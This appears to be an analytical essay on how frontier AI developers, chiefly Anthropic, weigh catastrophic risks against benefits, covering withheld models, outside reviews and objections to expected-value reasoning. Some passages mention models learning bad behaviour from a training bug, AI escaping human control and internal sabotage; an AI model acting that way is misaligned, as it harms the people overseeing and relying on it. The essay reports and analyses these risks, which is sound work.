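Anthropic counts only the benefits it adds beyond the rest of the industry. If a customer could get the same help from a rival's model, that help doesn't count. This strict standard suits a comparison with marginal risk, which is also the difference that one company makes.

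Some of the benefits come from steering AI toward good uses. For example, Anthropic gives nonprofits discounts of 70–75%, and more than 10,000 scientists used its connections to the scientific literature within 28 days. If these connections save each scientist two hours a month, worth $50 an hour, the total is $12 million a year. That is about the gain from removing a hundredth of one percent of the $110 billion pandemic risk. A single important discovery could be worth far more than the time saved, but the comparison suggests that the argument depends mainly on whether Anthropic makes AI safer overall.

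Anthropic says it reduces risk partly by making safety practices cheap enough for other developers to copy. It argues that only a company competing at the frontier can find out what these practices cost and how to make them cheaper. It cites testing and training methods that other developers now use, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written set of principles. Anthropic also informs governments and the public about the dangers of its systems, and believes that officials take it more seriously because it builds such systems itself. These warnings could reduce risk even if no rival adopted its practices.

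These are plausible benefits, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how much risk any of them removed. SB 53, the California law it supported, might have passed anyway, and university researchers might have developed some of the safety methods a little later. An estimate would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

If the same comparison counts Anthropic's good influence on other developers as a benefit, it should also count the harm Anthropic does by speeding up its rivals. Anthropic mentions that harm only as a caveat to its conclusion. In the earlier example of one careful developer among four careless ones, even a small influence on the others, good or bad, outweighed the careful developer's direct risk.

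Anthropic also writes that it doesn't see its place at the frontier as something to preserve regardless of the consequences. Its conclusion doesn't specify a level of risk at which it would give up that place.

### When safeguards slow down biology

Anthropic came closest to weighing a particular safeguard when it discussed novel chemical and biological weapons. In February its filters covered known types of weapons, but not everything that might help someone design a new one. Anthropic warned that extending the filters that far could have "serious costs to society" by holding back useful research in the life sciences. It was unsure whether any way of reducing the risk to a very low level would pass a cost-benefit test.

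The earlier estimates of expected damages from novel weapons show why this is hard to settle. In a hypothetical example, all of the risk from these weapons depends on help from AI, and wider filters would halve it. In the same example, AI adds $200 billion a year to the value of biological research, and the filters would block 5% of that, costing $10 billion a year.

| Probability used | Expected damages per year | Damages averted | Net gain from the filters |
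|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $11 billion | $5.5 billion | −$4.5 billion |
| Average | $18 billion | $9 billion | −$1 billion |
| High end | $220 billion | $110 billion | $100 billion |

The filters fail the test in the first two rows and pass easily in the third. Reducing the risk from half its original level to almost none would probably cost more per unit of risk removed, because the filters would have to block requests that look increasingly like ordinary biology.

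By July, Anthropic had chosen a compromise. For models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop such weapons, it promises to apply protections at least as strong as the existing ones to a wider set of uses, covering the most likely routes to a weapon. Starting with those routes makes economic sense because each blocked request removes more risk. Mowshowitz describes the filters on Mythos 5, one of that summer's models, as "draconian classifiers on everything biological", which suggests that Anthropic was by then willing to hinder biologists' work considerably. He reports no estimate of how much the filters hindered it.

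### The August verdict

Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in August but still held that its models pass the societal cost-benefit test, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company acknowledged that this could change as its models become more capable.

Mowshowitz reports that the list of benefits had grown to include the limits Anthropic had set on surveillance and autonomous weapons, its opposition to a federal law that would override state AI laws, its work on the character and welfare of its models, and its decision to delay Claude Mythos Preview, a model with dangerous hacking abilities. He thinks several of these claims have some merit, but he had hoped for much more from the company.

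Anthropic itself built the model that posed the danger, so delaying its release is a benefit of Anthropic's being at the frontier only if someone else would otherwise have built a similar model and released it less carefully. This assumption about competitors may well be true, but the size of the benefit depends on how soon they would have done it.

The August report contains more arithmetic than the February one, including the 1% pandemic example, the probabilities for novel weapons and the formula for misalignment. But neither Mowshowitz nor Benzinga reports a total for the risks or the benefits, so a reader can't tell by how much the company judged the benefits to exceed the risks. If expected damages had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion a year since February, benefits of $50 billion would still exceed them, but benefits of $1.5 billion would not.

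### Models held back

Developers have also accepted delay in particular cases. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, a publication from the University of Maryland, explains that Anthropic considered a broad release irresponsible because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic instead gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before less careful actors had equivalent models.

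Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers can do $10 billion of damage a month when a model is first released to everyone, and that this rate falls steadily to zero over six months as defenders fix the flaws the model can find. The total damage is $30 billion. If defenders get the model three months before anyone else, they will have fixed half of the flaws by the time attackers get it. The damage then starts at $5 billion a month and falls to zero over three months, for a total of $7.5 billion. A head start of half the time needed to fix all the flaws therefore averts three quarters of the damage, so a delay can be worthwhile even if a rival will soon release a similar model. In this example, the delay is worthwhile as long as everyone outside the program loses less than $22.5 billion of benefits in total during those three months.

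Anthropic released a later model in two configurations. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has added safeguards, and trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5. Most users lose only what the safeguards block, which is a much smaller loss than having no access.

OpenAI made a similar decision in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was slowing the release of its upcoming model, Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Unlike Anthropic's societal test, this reason puts the burden of proof on release and doesn't require anyone to estimate how much good the model would do. Such a rule is quick to apply and hard to argue away under commercial pressure. The company weighs costs and benefits earlier, when it decides which capabilities to call critical and how much evidence it needs to rule them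 out.

Such a rule can still be expensive. For the developer in the previous section with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a month's delay costs up to $4.2 billion. If the danger is a $200 billion cyberattack, the delay has to lower its probability by 2.1 percentage points to break even, a hundred times the cut needed for a $20 trillion catastrophe. That is a large reduction to expect from one month, though the required reduction would be smaller if the model could cause many such attacks or if most of the sales were postponed rather than lost.

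A developer's rule for when to delay a system can include exceptions based on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework, for example, makes an exception when a rival lacks comparable safeguards. A capability that would justify a delay for the first company to reach it may therefore not justify one for the third.

Mowshowitz mentions another case at OpenAI, which paused its training runs for two weeks after safety failures that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A complete two-week stop loses about as much research time as a 4% slowdown lasting a year. Anthropic restarted some of the training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after finding that a bug had caused the model to learn bad behavior, although fixing the bug had already corrected most of it. Both companies gave something up by taking these precautions, but the accounts of them, like those of the Mythos Preview and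 Astra decisions, give the reason without a figure for what the company or its users lost.

The Mythos Preview and Astra decisions both concerned cyberattacks, which are not one of the main threats in Anthropic's Risk Reports. The societal test therefore leaves out the danger that led to Anthropic's best-known delay. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks the reports have to deal with them in practice.

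### Model 2

The August report also revealed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release and that Model 2 is one of them, so by its account the model is not being withheld for safety reasons.

Mowshowitz suggests other possible reasons. Model 2 may be specialized for internal work, or Anthropic may consider it too dangerous to release or worry that it would speed up competitors. It is only 1.5 points ahead on the company's general index of capabilities, which he equates with about a month of progress. But on a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's own research, it solved 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The public loses little by not having Model 2 if the index is the better guide, but Anthropic has kept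 a considerable advantage for itself if the research test is.

Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, unless they steal it. It doesn't prevent sabotage inside the company or a dangerous acceleration of research. Axios reports that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that if other companies slowed down and Anthropic did not pause internally, Anthropic would most likely be the first to build artificial general intelligence. Keeping a model internal can therefore deprive the public of its benefits while leaving some of the largest risks in place. Anthropic took one precaution by first deploying Model 2 in a few places with better controls.

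### A company judging its own case

Mowshowitz writes of the August verdict that "they would think that", arguing that Anthropic can't be objective about whether its own work should continue. He can see both sides of that question, and thinks much depends on how the company behaves in the future.

Developers have a large financial interest in passing the test. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on November 19, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. If admitting that development failed the test reduced that value by a tenth, shareholders would lose $150 billion. Even so, the company's own officers normally make the final decision.

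An honest analyst can still distort the comparison. Suppose she leans toward the hopeful reading of the evidence at each step, so that her estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, the damage it would do and the fraction of harm that gets past safeguards are each half the correct value. Her expected damages are then an eighth of what they should be. If she also overestimates the benefits by a factor of two, her ratio of benefits to damages is 16 times too high. Each error is small compared with the uncertainty in the numbers, so a colleague would have trouble objecting to any one of them.

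The company also controls the thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again on July 8, a week before the August report's cutoff date for the models it covers. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been difficult to define. That is believable, and a bad definition is worth fixing. Still, Mowshowitz expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to move the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He wants companies to honor thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because otherwise the commitment is worth little.

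Harsher criticism came the day before the share sale, in a statement led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and, as Constantin (2026) points out in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the accelerationist known as Beff Jezos.

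Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its commitment on absolute risk, so the charge that it did so quietly is hard to defend. The charge that it is racing is more serious, and Anthropic responds by arguing against pausing alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on the whole industry to slow down. That call is consistent with refusing to slow down alone, but it doesn't show that refusing is right.

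The statement contains no estimate of risks or benefits, so it can't show that the verdict is wrong, but it does suggest a downside that a calculation could include. If a reputation for safety helps Anthropic raise money and recruit researchers, and it uses them to build more powerful models sooner, the reputation contributes to the acceleration that its ratings leave out.

### What outside reviewers found

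METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed the sections of both Risk Reports on automated research. In May METR (2026) published two versions of its February review, one of the text it originally received and one that anticipated changes to that text, and advised readers to use the original. Even in the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. The conclusion could still be true, but the criticism weakened a premise of the February verdict, which relied on low ratings for all four threats.

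The result in August was more favorable. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A model crosses it, roughly, when AI progress reaches twice the pace expected without much help from AI and automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

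Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

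The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, which is far less than the uncertainty in the measurement and barely changes the expected damages. Under the policy, however, crossing the threshold can oblige Anthropic to commission an outside review or, if it has a clear lead, to delay a model, so the company had a reason to prefer a number just below the threshold. A published range would have served readers better by showing how close the models were.

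### What reviewers can see and publish

METR had unusually good access for its second review, which was part of a larger study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on tests, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

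Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. The report includes a table describing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, but readers cannot check much of what was removed.

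Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That decision involved weighing better public scrutiny against the chance that publishing more might accelerate a dangerous race. The same information is commercially valuable, so an outsider can't tell how much of the redaction is for safety rather than for the company's benefit. Anthropic also left acceleration out of its February ratings, which is a little awkward given that it considers acceleration serious enough to withhold evidence.

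The policy provides for a stricter review. Anthropic must choose reviewers who have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The reviewers see the full Risk Report, except what Anthropic must remove for legal reasons, and may publish any criticism that doesn't disclose confidential information. They also say whether they agree with the redactions in the public version. This review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The trust can request one at any other time, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't for the August report.

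These arrangements partly address the conflict of interest. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice, which suggests that the company can't silence its reviewers. At least 200 employees also see each report without redactions, which makes it harder to mislead the public about what the full version contains. Anthropic's willingness to publish embarrassing failures also counts in its favor. Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring for that reason, provided the company isn't leaving out worse failures.

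METR's reviews cover only one category of risk, and the verdict also depends on the benefits. Under the policy, reviewers comment on the quality of the risk analysis and on ways to reduce risk. They may dispute any key claim, but assessing whether the benefits are real is not specifically part of their task. To find out, an outside reviewer could ask rival developers which safety practices they had taken from Anthropic and what they would have done otherwise, or ask legislators whether Anthropic's support had changed any votes. The trust can already request a review of any part of a Risk Report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should at least have the next report reviewed.

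## Objections to deciding by expected value

Some critics argue that an analyst who has the right probabilities and damages can still make a bad decision by multiplying them and comparing the product with a cost.

### Losses with no finite average

The expected loss can be infinite if larger losses don't become rare fast enough. Suppose γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value, is 2. Well-being is then −1/c, where c is consumption as a share of today's level, so a fall in consumption from 1 to c lowers well-being by 1/c − 1. The table shows how much each size of fall adds to the expected loss if each is 10 times rarer than the one before, and if each is 100 times rarer.

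| Share of consumption left | Loss of well-being | Probability (10 times rarer each step) | Adds to expected loss | Probability (100 times rarer each step) | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1% | 0.090 | 1% | 0.090 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.1% | 0.099 | 0.01% | 0.0099 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.01% | 0.100 | 0.0001% | 0.0010 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.001% | 0.100 | 0.000001% | 0.0001 |

If each fall is 10 times rarer than the one before, every row adds about 0.1 no matter how far the table continues, so the expected loss is infinite. If each is 100 times rarer, the total approaches about 0.101.

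The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that catastrophes with no known upper limit can have an infinite expected loss because nobody knows how widely outcomes vary. If an analyst knows the spread of a bell curve, an outcome five standard deviations below the average has a probability of 1 in 3.5 million. If she has to estimate the spread from about ten observations, the probability rises to about 1 in 3,700. More observations help, but they mostly come from ordinary years and reveal little about extreme ones.

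In Weitzman's model, the heavy tail is in the logarithm of consumption, which makes it far worse than either case in the table. With ten observations, twenty successive tenfold falls in consumption are about 1,000 times less likely than ten, but 10 billion times as harmful when γ is 2. With any finite amount of data, the harm eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks as the collapse gets larger. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem".

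People would starve long before consumption fell that far, so he set a minimum, or floor, for consumption. The floor is about 1% of today's level if avoiding death is worth 100 times a year's consumption, or about 0.1% if the survival of civilization is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption. This makes the expected loss finite, but its size depends on the floor. If each fall in the table is 10 times rarer than the one before, lowering the floor tenfold adds about 0.1 to the expected loss.

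William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs two strong conditions. Well-being must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and extreme falls must be likely enough. In a simplified version, the chance that consumption drops below a fraction c of today's level is proportional to cᵃ, and the expected loss is finite if

γ < 1 + a

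In the table, a is 1 when each fall is 10 times rarer and 2 when it is 100 times rarer, so only the second case meets the condition.

Nordhaus thought the first condition was unrealistic. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could reduce consumption to zero, even if the chance of an impact is 1 in 10²⁰ or far lower. To test the second condition, he examined ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates of a ranged from about 2.4, for the worst collapses, to 4.5. If a is 3, the expected loss is infinite only if γ is at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find.

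This is good evidence about wars and depressions but weaker evidence about AI, because a country in collapse can still trade with its neighbors and receive aid, and no economic record can include human extinction. Nordhaus himself listed "robotic enslavement" among the extreme events that deserve attention.

His first point is more useful here. Any finite value for human extinction puts a ceiling on D, so the expected damages can't be infinite. They can still depend almost entirely on the rarest events. Nordhaus suggests testing for this by planning for a once-in-a-century event, then for rarer ones, and seeing whether the best policy stops changing. His example is building rules for earthquakes. For AI, a planner who ignored everything rarer than once a century would miss nearly all of the expected deaths implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, because those deaths come from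 rare catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. Yet even if every such catastrophe killed everyone, the expected deaths would be only ten times higher.

Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include policies. A decision depends on how much a safeguard reduces the expected loss, and a catastrophe that no available policy can prevent doesn't affect the choice, however bad it is. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman (2011) replied to his critics that he cared far more about the basic ideas than the particular form he had given them. A weaker form of his warning applies to AI. The value an analyst puts on extinction can decide the result, and estimates of that value differ enormously.

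### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in return for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will do this. The expected value of the promise is therefore 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

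The calculation assumes that the value of happy days always grows in proportion to their number, that even an absurd promise has some chance of being true, that this chance doesn't shrink as the promise grows, and that Pascal should choose the option with the highest expected value. Earlier in the story, Pascal rejects a smaller offer on the grounds that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less believable than one of 100. This defense works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows.

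In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton rejects the third assumption and argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise they will sometimes ruin themselves for almost no chance of gain. He also uses the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with every coin toss until the first head. The average prize is infinite, so someone who maximizes expected value would pay any price to play, although half of all games end after one toss with the smallest prize.

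Ignoring risks below a probability cutoff creates other problems. A risk of 1% per century is also a risk of about 1 in 5.3 billion per minute, so a company could get almost any risk below the cutoff by assessing it over short enough periods. Barrington (2022) adds in *Deontological decision theory* that people who ignore small probabilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one. If the probability of an accident were below a developer's cutoff, the developer would have no reason to care whether it would kill a thousand people or everyone.

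Fanaticism is the view that for any modest good and any tiny probability, there is some prize so large that the tiny chance of winning it is better than getting the modest good for certain. Most philosophers try to avoid this conclusion, but *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends it. In the paper's main example, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria or pay for research that has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Fanaticism implies that funding the research is better.

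One of Wilkinson's arguments uses a series of trades. Suppose someone can repeatedly accept a 1% smaller chance of winning for a prize ten times as large. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after about 2,300 trades the chance of winning is one in ten billion. To avoid fanaticism, they have to turn down one of these trades. Wilkinson also argues that opponents of fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

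He answers people who find fanaticism absurd by arguing that human intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings weaken the intuition against fanaticism but don't give a positive reason to accept it.

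This dispute matters less for AI than the size of the possible harm suggests, because the probabilities of catastrophe that forecasters and developers give are far higher than those in the philosophers' examples.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, per year to 2030 (median expert, rapid progress) | About 1 in 450 |
| A month's delay prevents a $20 trillion catastrophe (break-even point in the earlier example) | 1 in 4,800 |
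| An American dies in a car accident, per year | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Catastrophe from novel weapons, per year (Anthropic's low estimate) | 1 in 200,000 |
| The mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| The malaria donor's $2,000 creates infinitely many lives | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |

People wear seat belts to guard against risks with probabilities like those in the middle of the table, so a company or government that acts on such probabilities is not being fanatical.

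The probabilities are much smaller for one person's contribution. If an engineer's extra evening of testing lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, the evening is worth $80,000, counting eight billion lives at $10 million each. If the true reduction is one in a quadrillion, it is worth $80. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares working on such risks with voting, which can be worthwhile although one vote almost never decides an election. The comparison is fair, but there is some basis for estimating the chance that a vote matters, while nobody has evidence that could show whether the engineer lowers the risk by a trillionth or a quadrillionth.

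If future people are counted, the expected deaths can be enormous however small the probability of catastrophe. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. With Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, the figure is 10 billion. With Bostrom's largest estimates, even a probability of 1 in 10³⁰ implies trillions of expected deaths, and Häggström points out that crossing a street may be more likely than that to set off a global disaster. He gives the 8,000 deaths serious weight but doesn't treat the calculation as decisive. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes a joke of this reasoning with a story in which a stranger in a pub uses the long-term future to argue for a free pint from Pascal's descendant.

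*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2025) argues that Pascal can decide by expected value and still discount the tiny chance of a great reward from the mugger, if refusing leaves open many equally tiny chances of equally great rewards. For example, if he keeps his wallet, he might meet a more generous magician tomorrow. This is a good reason to disregard a story about AI that has no evidence behind it, because an equally unsupported story could favor the opposite decision. It doesn't justify disregarding a danger for which tests or experts provide evidence.

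### Losses that end the game

Averages can mislead when good years are unable to make up for a bad one. After extinction or a permanent loss of human control, there are no good years left. If the annual risk of such a loss is 1%, the chance of surviving a century is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366

or about 37%. With an annual risk of 0.1% it is 90%, and with 2% it is 13%.

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This makes sense when luck has time to even out, but an unrecoverable loss ends the series. Suppose a society can repeatedly make a bet with a 60% chance of tripling everything it has and a 40% chance of losing it all. Each bet raises its expected wealth by 80%. After ten bets, the society has on average 357 times what it started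 with, but there is a 99.4% chance that it has nothing.

Defenders of expected value can reply that a correct estimate of the damages, D, already includes the lost future. Suppose AI brings the world $5 trillion of benefits a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. An analyst who counts only one year of lost output, $110 trillion, gets expected damages of $1.1 trillion and concludes that the benefits are worth the risk. If she counts all future output, discounted at 3% a year, D is about $3,700 trillion and the expected damages are $37 trillion a year, far more than the benefits, even before she puts a value on the lives lost.

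That reply corrects the most common mistake, but it doesn't work for the tripling bet, where the calculation already includes everything the society could lose. The better answer is that each further gain in wealth is worth less than the last. On Jones's scale from death (0) to infinite income (7), an average American is at 6 and a 60% chance of infinite income is worth only 4.2, so the American should refuse the first bet. Someone who thinks each extra happy life is worth as much as the last can't use this answer, and must either keep betting or give survival some priority over expected value.

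Risks that are acceptable individually can also add up to one that is not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and he put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of surviving 35 of them. Keeping the total risk to 2% over 35 releases would require limiting each one to about 0.06%.

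The 37% figure assumes that the danger lasts all century. If a 1% annual risk disappeared after ten years because researchers had learned to make AI safe, the chance of survival would be about 90%. An analyst therefore needs to estimate both this year's risk and how long the danger will last.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Häggström asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car, so any sensible passenger would refuse.

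An expected-value comparison gives the same answer. A 1% chance of killing four people has expected damages of $400,000, at $10 million per life. Saving each of them five minutes is worth about $17 in total, at $50 an hour. The jump would be worth taking only if the risk were below about 1 in 2.4 million, which the passengers might also accept.

An action can pass the expected-value test without the consent of everyone it puts at risk. Suppose instead that the driver will earn $500,000 if he arrives on time and the passengers will get nothing. The total gain now exceeds the $400,000 of expected damages, so jumping passes the test. The passengers still have good reason to object, because the driver would be risking their lives for his own profit.

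Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström named three differences between the taxi and the release of a powerful model. Nobody knows the probability of a disaster from the model, far more is at stake, and only the driver asks the people he puts at risk. Häggström thinks all three call for more restraint from AI companies than from the driver. The higher stakes are a less clear reason for restraint than the other two, since a powerful model could also do far more good than saving five minutes.

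He doesn't think the medical rule of informed consent can settle the matter, because letting every person veto a project that affects everyone would prevent all large projects, while denying them a veto would expose some people to a risk they hadn't agreed to. He therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He also notes that Anthropic's chief executive put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10–25% in 2023, so the companies' leaders can't say they were unaware of it.

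Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that every policy imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them. Roads, power plants and new medicines all kill some of these people. Delaying AI also imposes a risk, because patients who never agreed to wait could die of a disease that AI would have cured. A rule against imposing any risk without consent would therefore forbid both releasing a model and delaying its release.

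The comparison with driving defeats an absolute rule against imposing risk on others, but it doesn't answer a complaint about who gains and who bears the risk. Drivers endanger one another, but most people also benefit from roads, and voters can replace the legislators who set speed limits. The owners of an AI company may keep much of the profit, while people who have never used its products share the danger and have no vote on the release.

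Suppose a release is worth $1 trillion to a billion customers and exposes all eight billion people to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The expected damages are $800 billion, so the release passes a cost-benefit test. But the other seven billion people get nothing and each bear a risk valued at $100. The customers could pay them $700 billion and still gain $200 billion after allowing for their own risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires only that the winners could pay such compensation, not that they do. Actual payments would make the release much fairer, although they would be worthless to anyone who died.

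Asking for collective consent wouldn't always lead to more caution, since old and sick voters may prefer faster AI development. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in the West want to slow the race toward superintelligence, but polls are weaker evidence of consent than a vote by people who have heard both sides.

### Limits on tolerable risk

Many regulators, including Britain's nuclear regulators, limit the risk an activity may pose, whatever its benefits. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

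A fixed limit on risk can protect individuals from bearing a large risk for other people's benefit. It also means a regulator doesn't have to assign a monetary value to every benefit. But the limit is difficult to choose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that most regulators seem to copy limits from other industries or countries, and few work out the costs and benefits systematically.

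The results can be inconsistent. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances sets the unacceptable annual probability at 1 in 10,000, while a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations sets it at 1 in a billion. At $10 million per death, the expected damages are $1 million a year at the British limit and $10 a year at the Swiss limit.

A limit also depends on how broadly the regulator defines the risk. American rocket-launch rules used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If regulators set a limit for each AI model, they would have to tighten it as the number of models grows, or the total risk could rise without any developer exceeding the limit.

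British safety law adds a second rule for risks that are neither intolerable nor negligible. Operators must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A safeguard that costs $15 million and averts $10 million of expected damages fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a regulator could still require it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. Critics call the rule vague and say it encourages excessive caution, but it does make the operator justify leaving out a safeguard.

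The table applies the British nuclear limits (1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year) to three hypothetical AI releases that could cause human extinction. It values eight billion lives at $10 million each.

| Annual risk of extinction | Expected damages per year | Benefits per year | Expected-value comparison | British nuclear limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | $16 trillion | $20 trillion | Release | Unacceptable |
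| 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion | $1 trillion | Release | Reduce risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate |
| 1 in 10 million | $8 billion | $5 billion | Don't release | Broadly acceptable |

A limit on each person's risk can be stricter or looser than an expected-value test. At a risk of 1 in 5,000, the limit forbids a release whose estimated benefits exceed its expected damages by $4 trillion a year. At a risk of 1 in 10 million, it permits a release that does more harm than good on average, because it doesn't take into account that everyone would die together.

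At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the two approaches disagree about safeguards. A safeguard that halves the risk averts $400 billion in expected damages a year. If it costs $600 billion, it fails the expected-value comparison, but the British rule would probably require it.

Regulators often set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people, but extending those limits to extinction makes them extremely low. Suppose the tolerable annual probability is 1 in a million for an accident that kills 1,000 people, and falls in proportion to the number killed. For eight billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 8 trillion. No one could show that an AI system meets such a limit, because the chance of an error in the safety analysis would be vastly greater.

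A sensible compromise is to combine the methods. A ceiling would rule out the greatest risks, however large the estimated benefits. For risks below the ceiling, a developer would still have to show that the benefits exceed the expected damages, and to add safeguards until the cost of adding more was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This would block the first and third releases in the table and require more work on the second.

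### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues consider how AI companies could use such limits. Under a risk threshold, for example, a model must not raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Most companies instead use capability thresholds, which call for more safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon.

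Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but they are only a rough guide to risk. The danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. A company that looks only at what a model could do may add expensive safeguards against a very unlikely harm, or set stricter thresholds for one danger than for another equally serious one.

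Koessler and colleagues argue that risk estimates should inform decisions but not yet determine them, because the estimates are so unreliable. Under their proposal, a company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the ways a model could lead to harm, and estimates which capabilities would push the risk over that limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those capabilities become the thresholds that staff test for.

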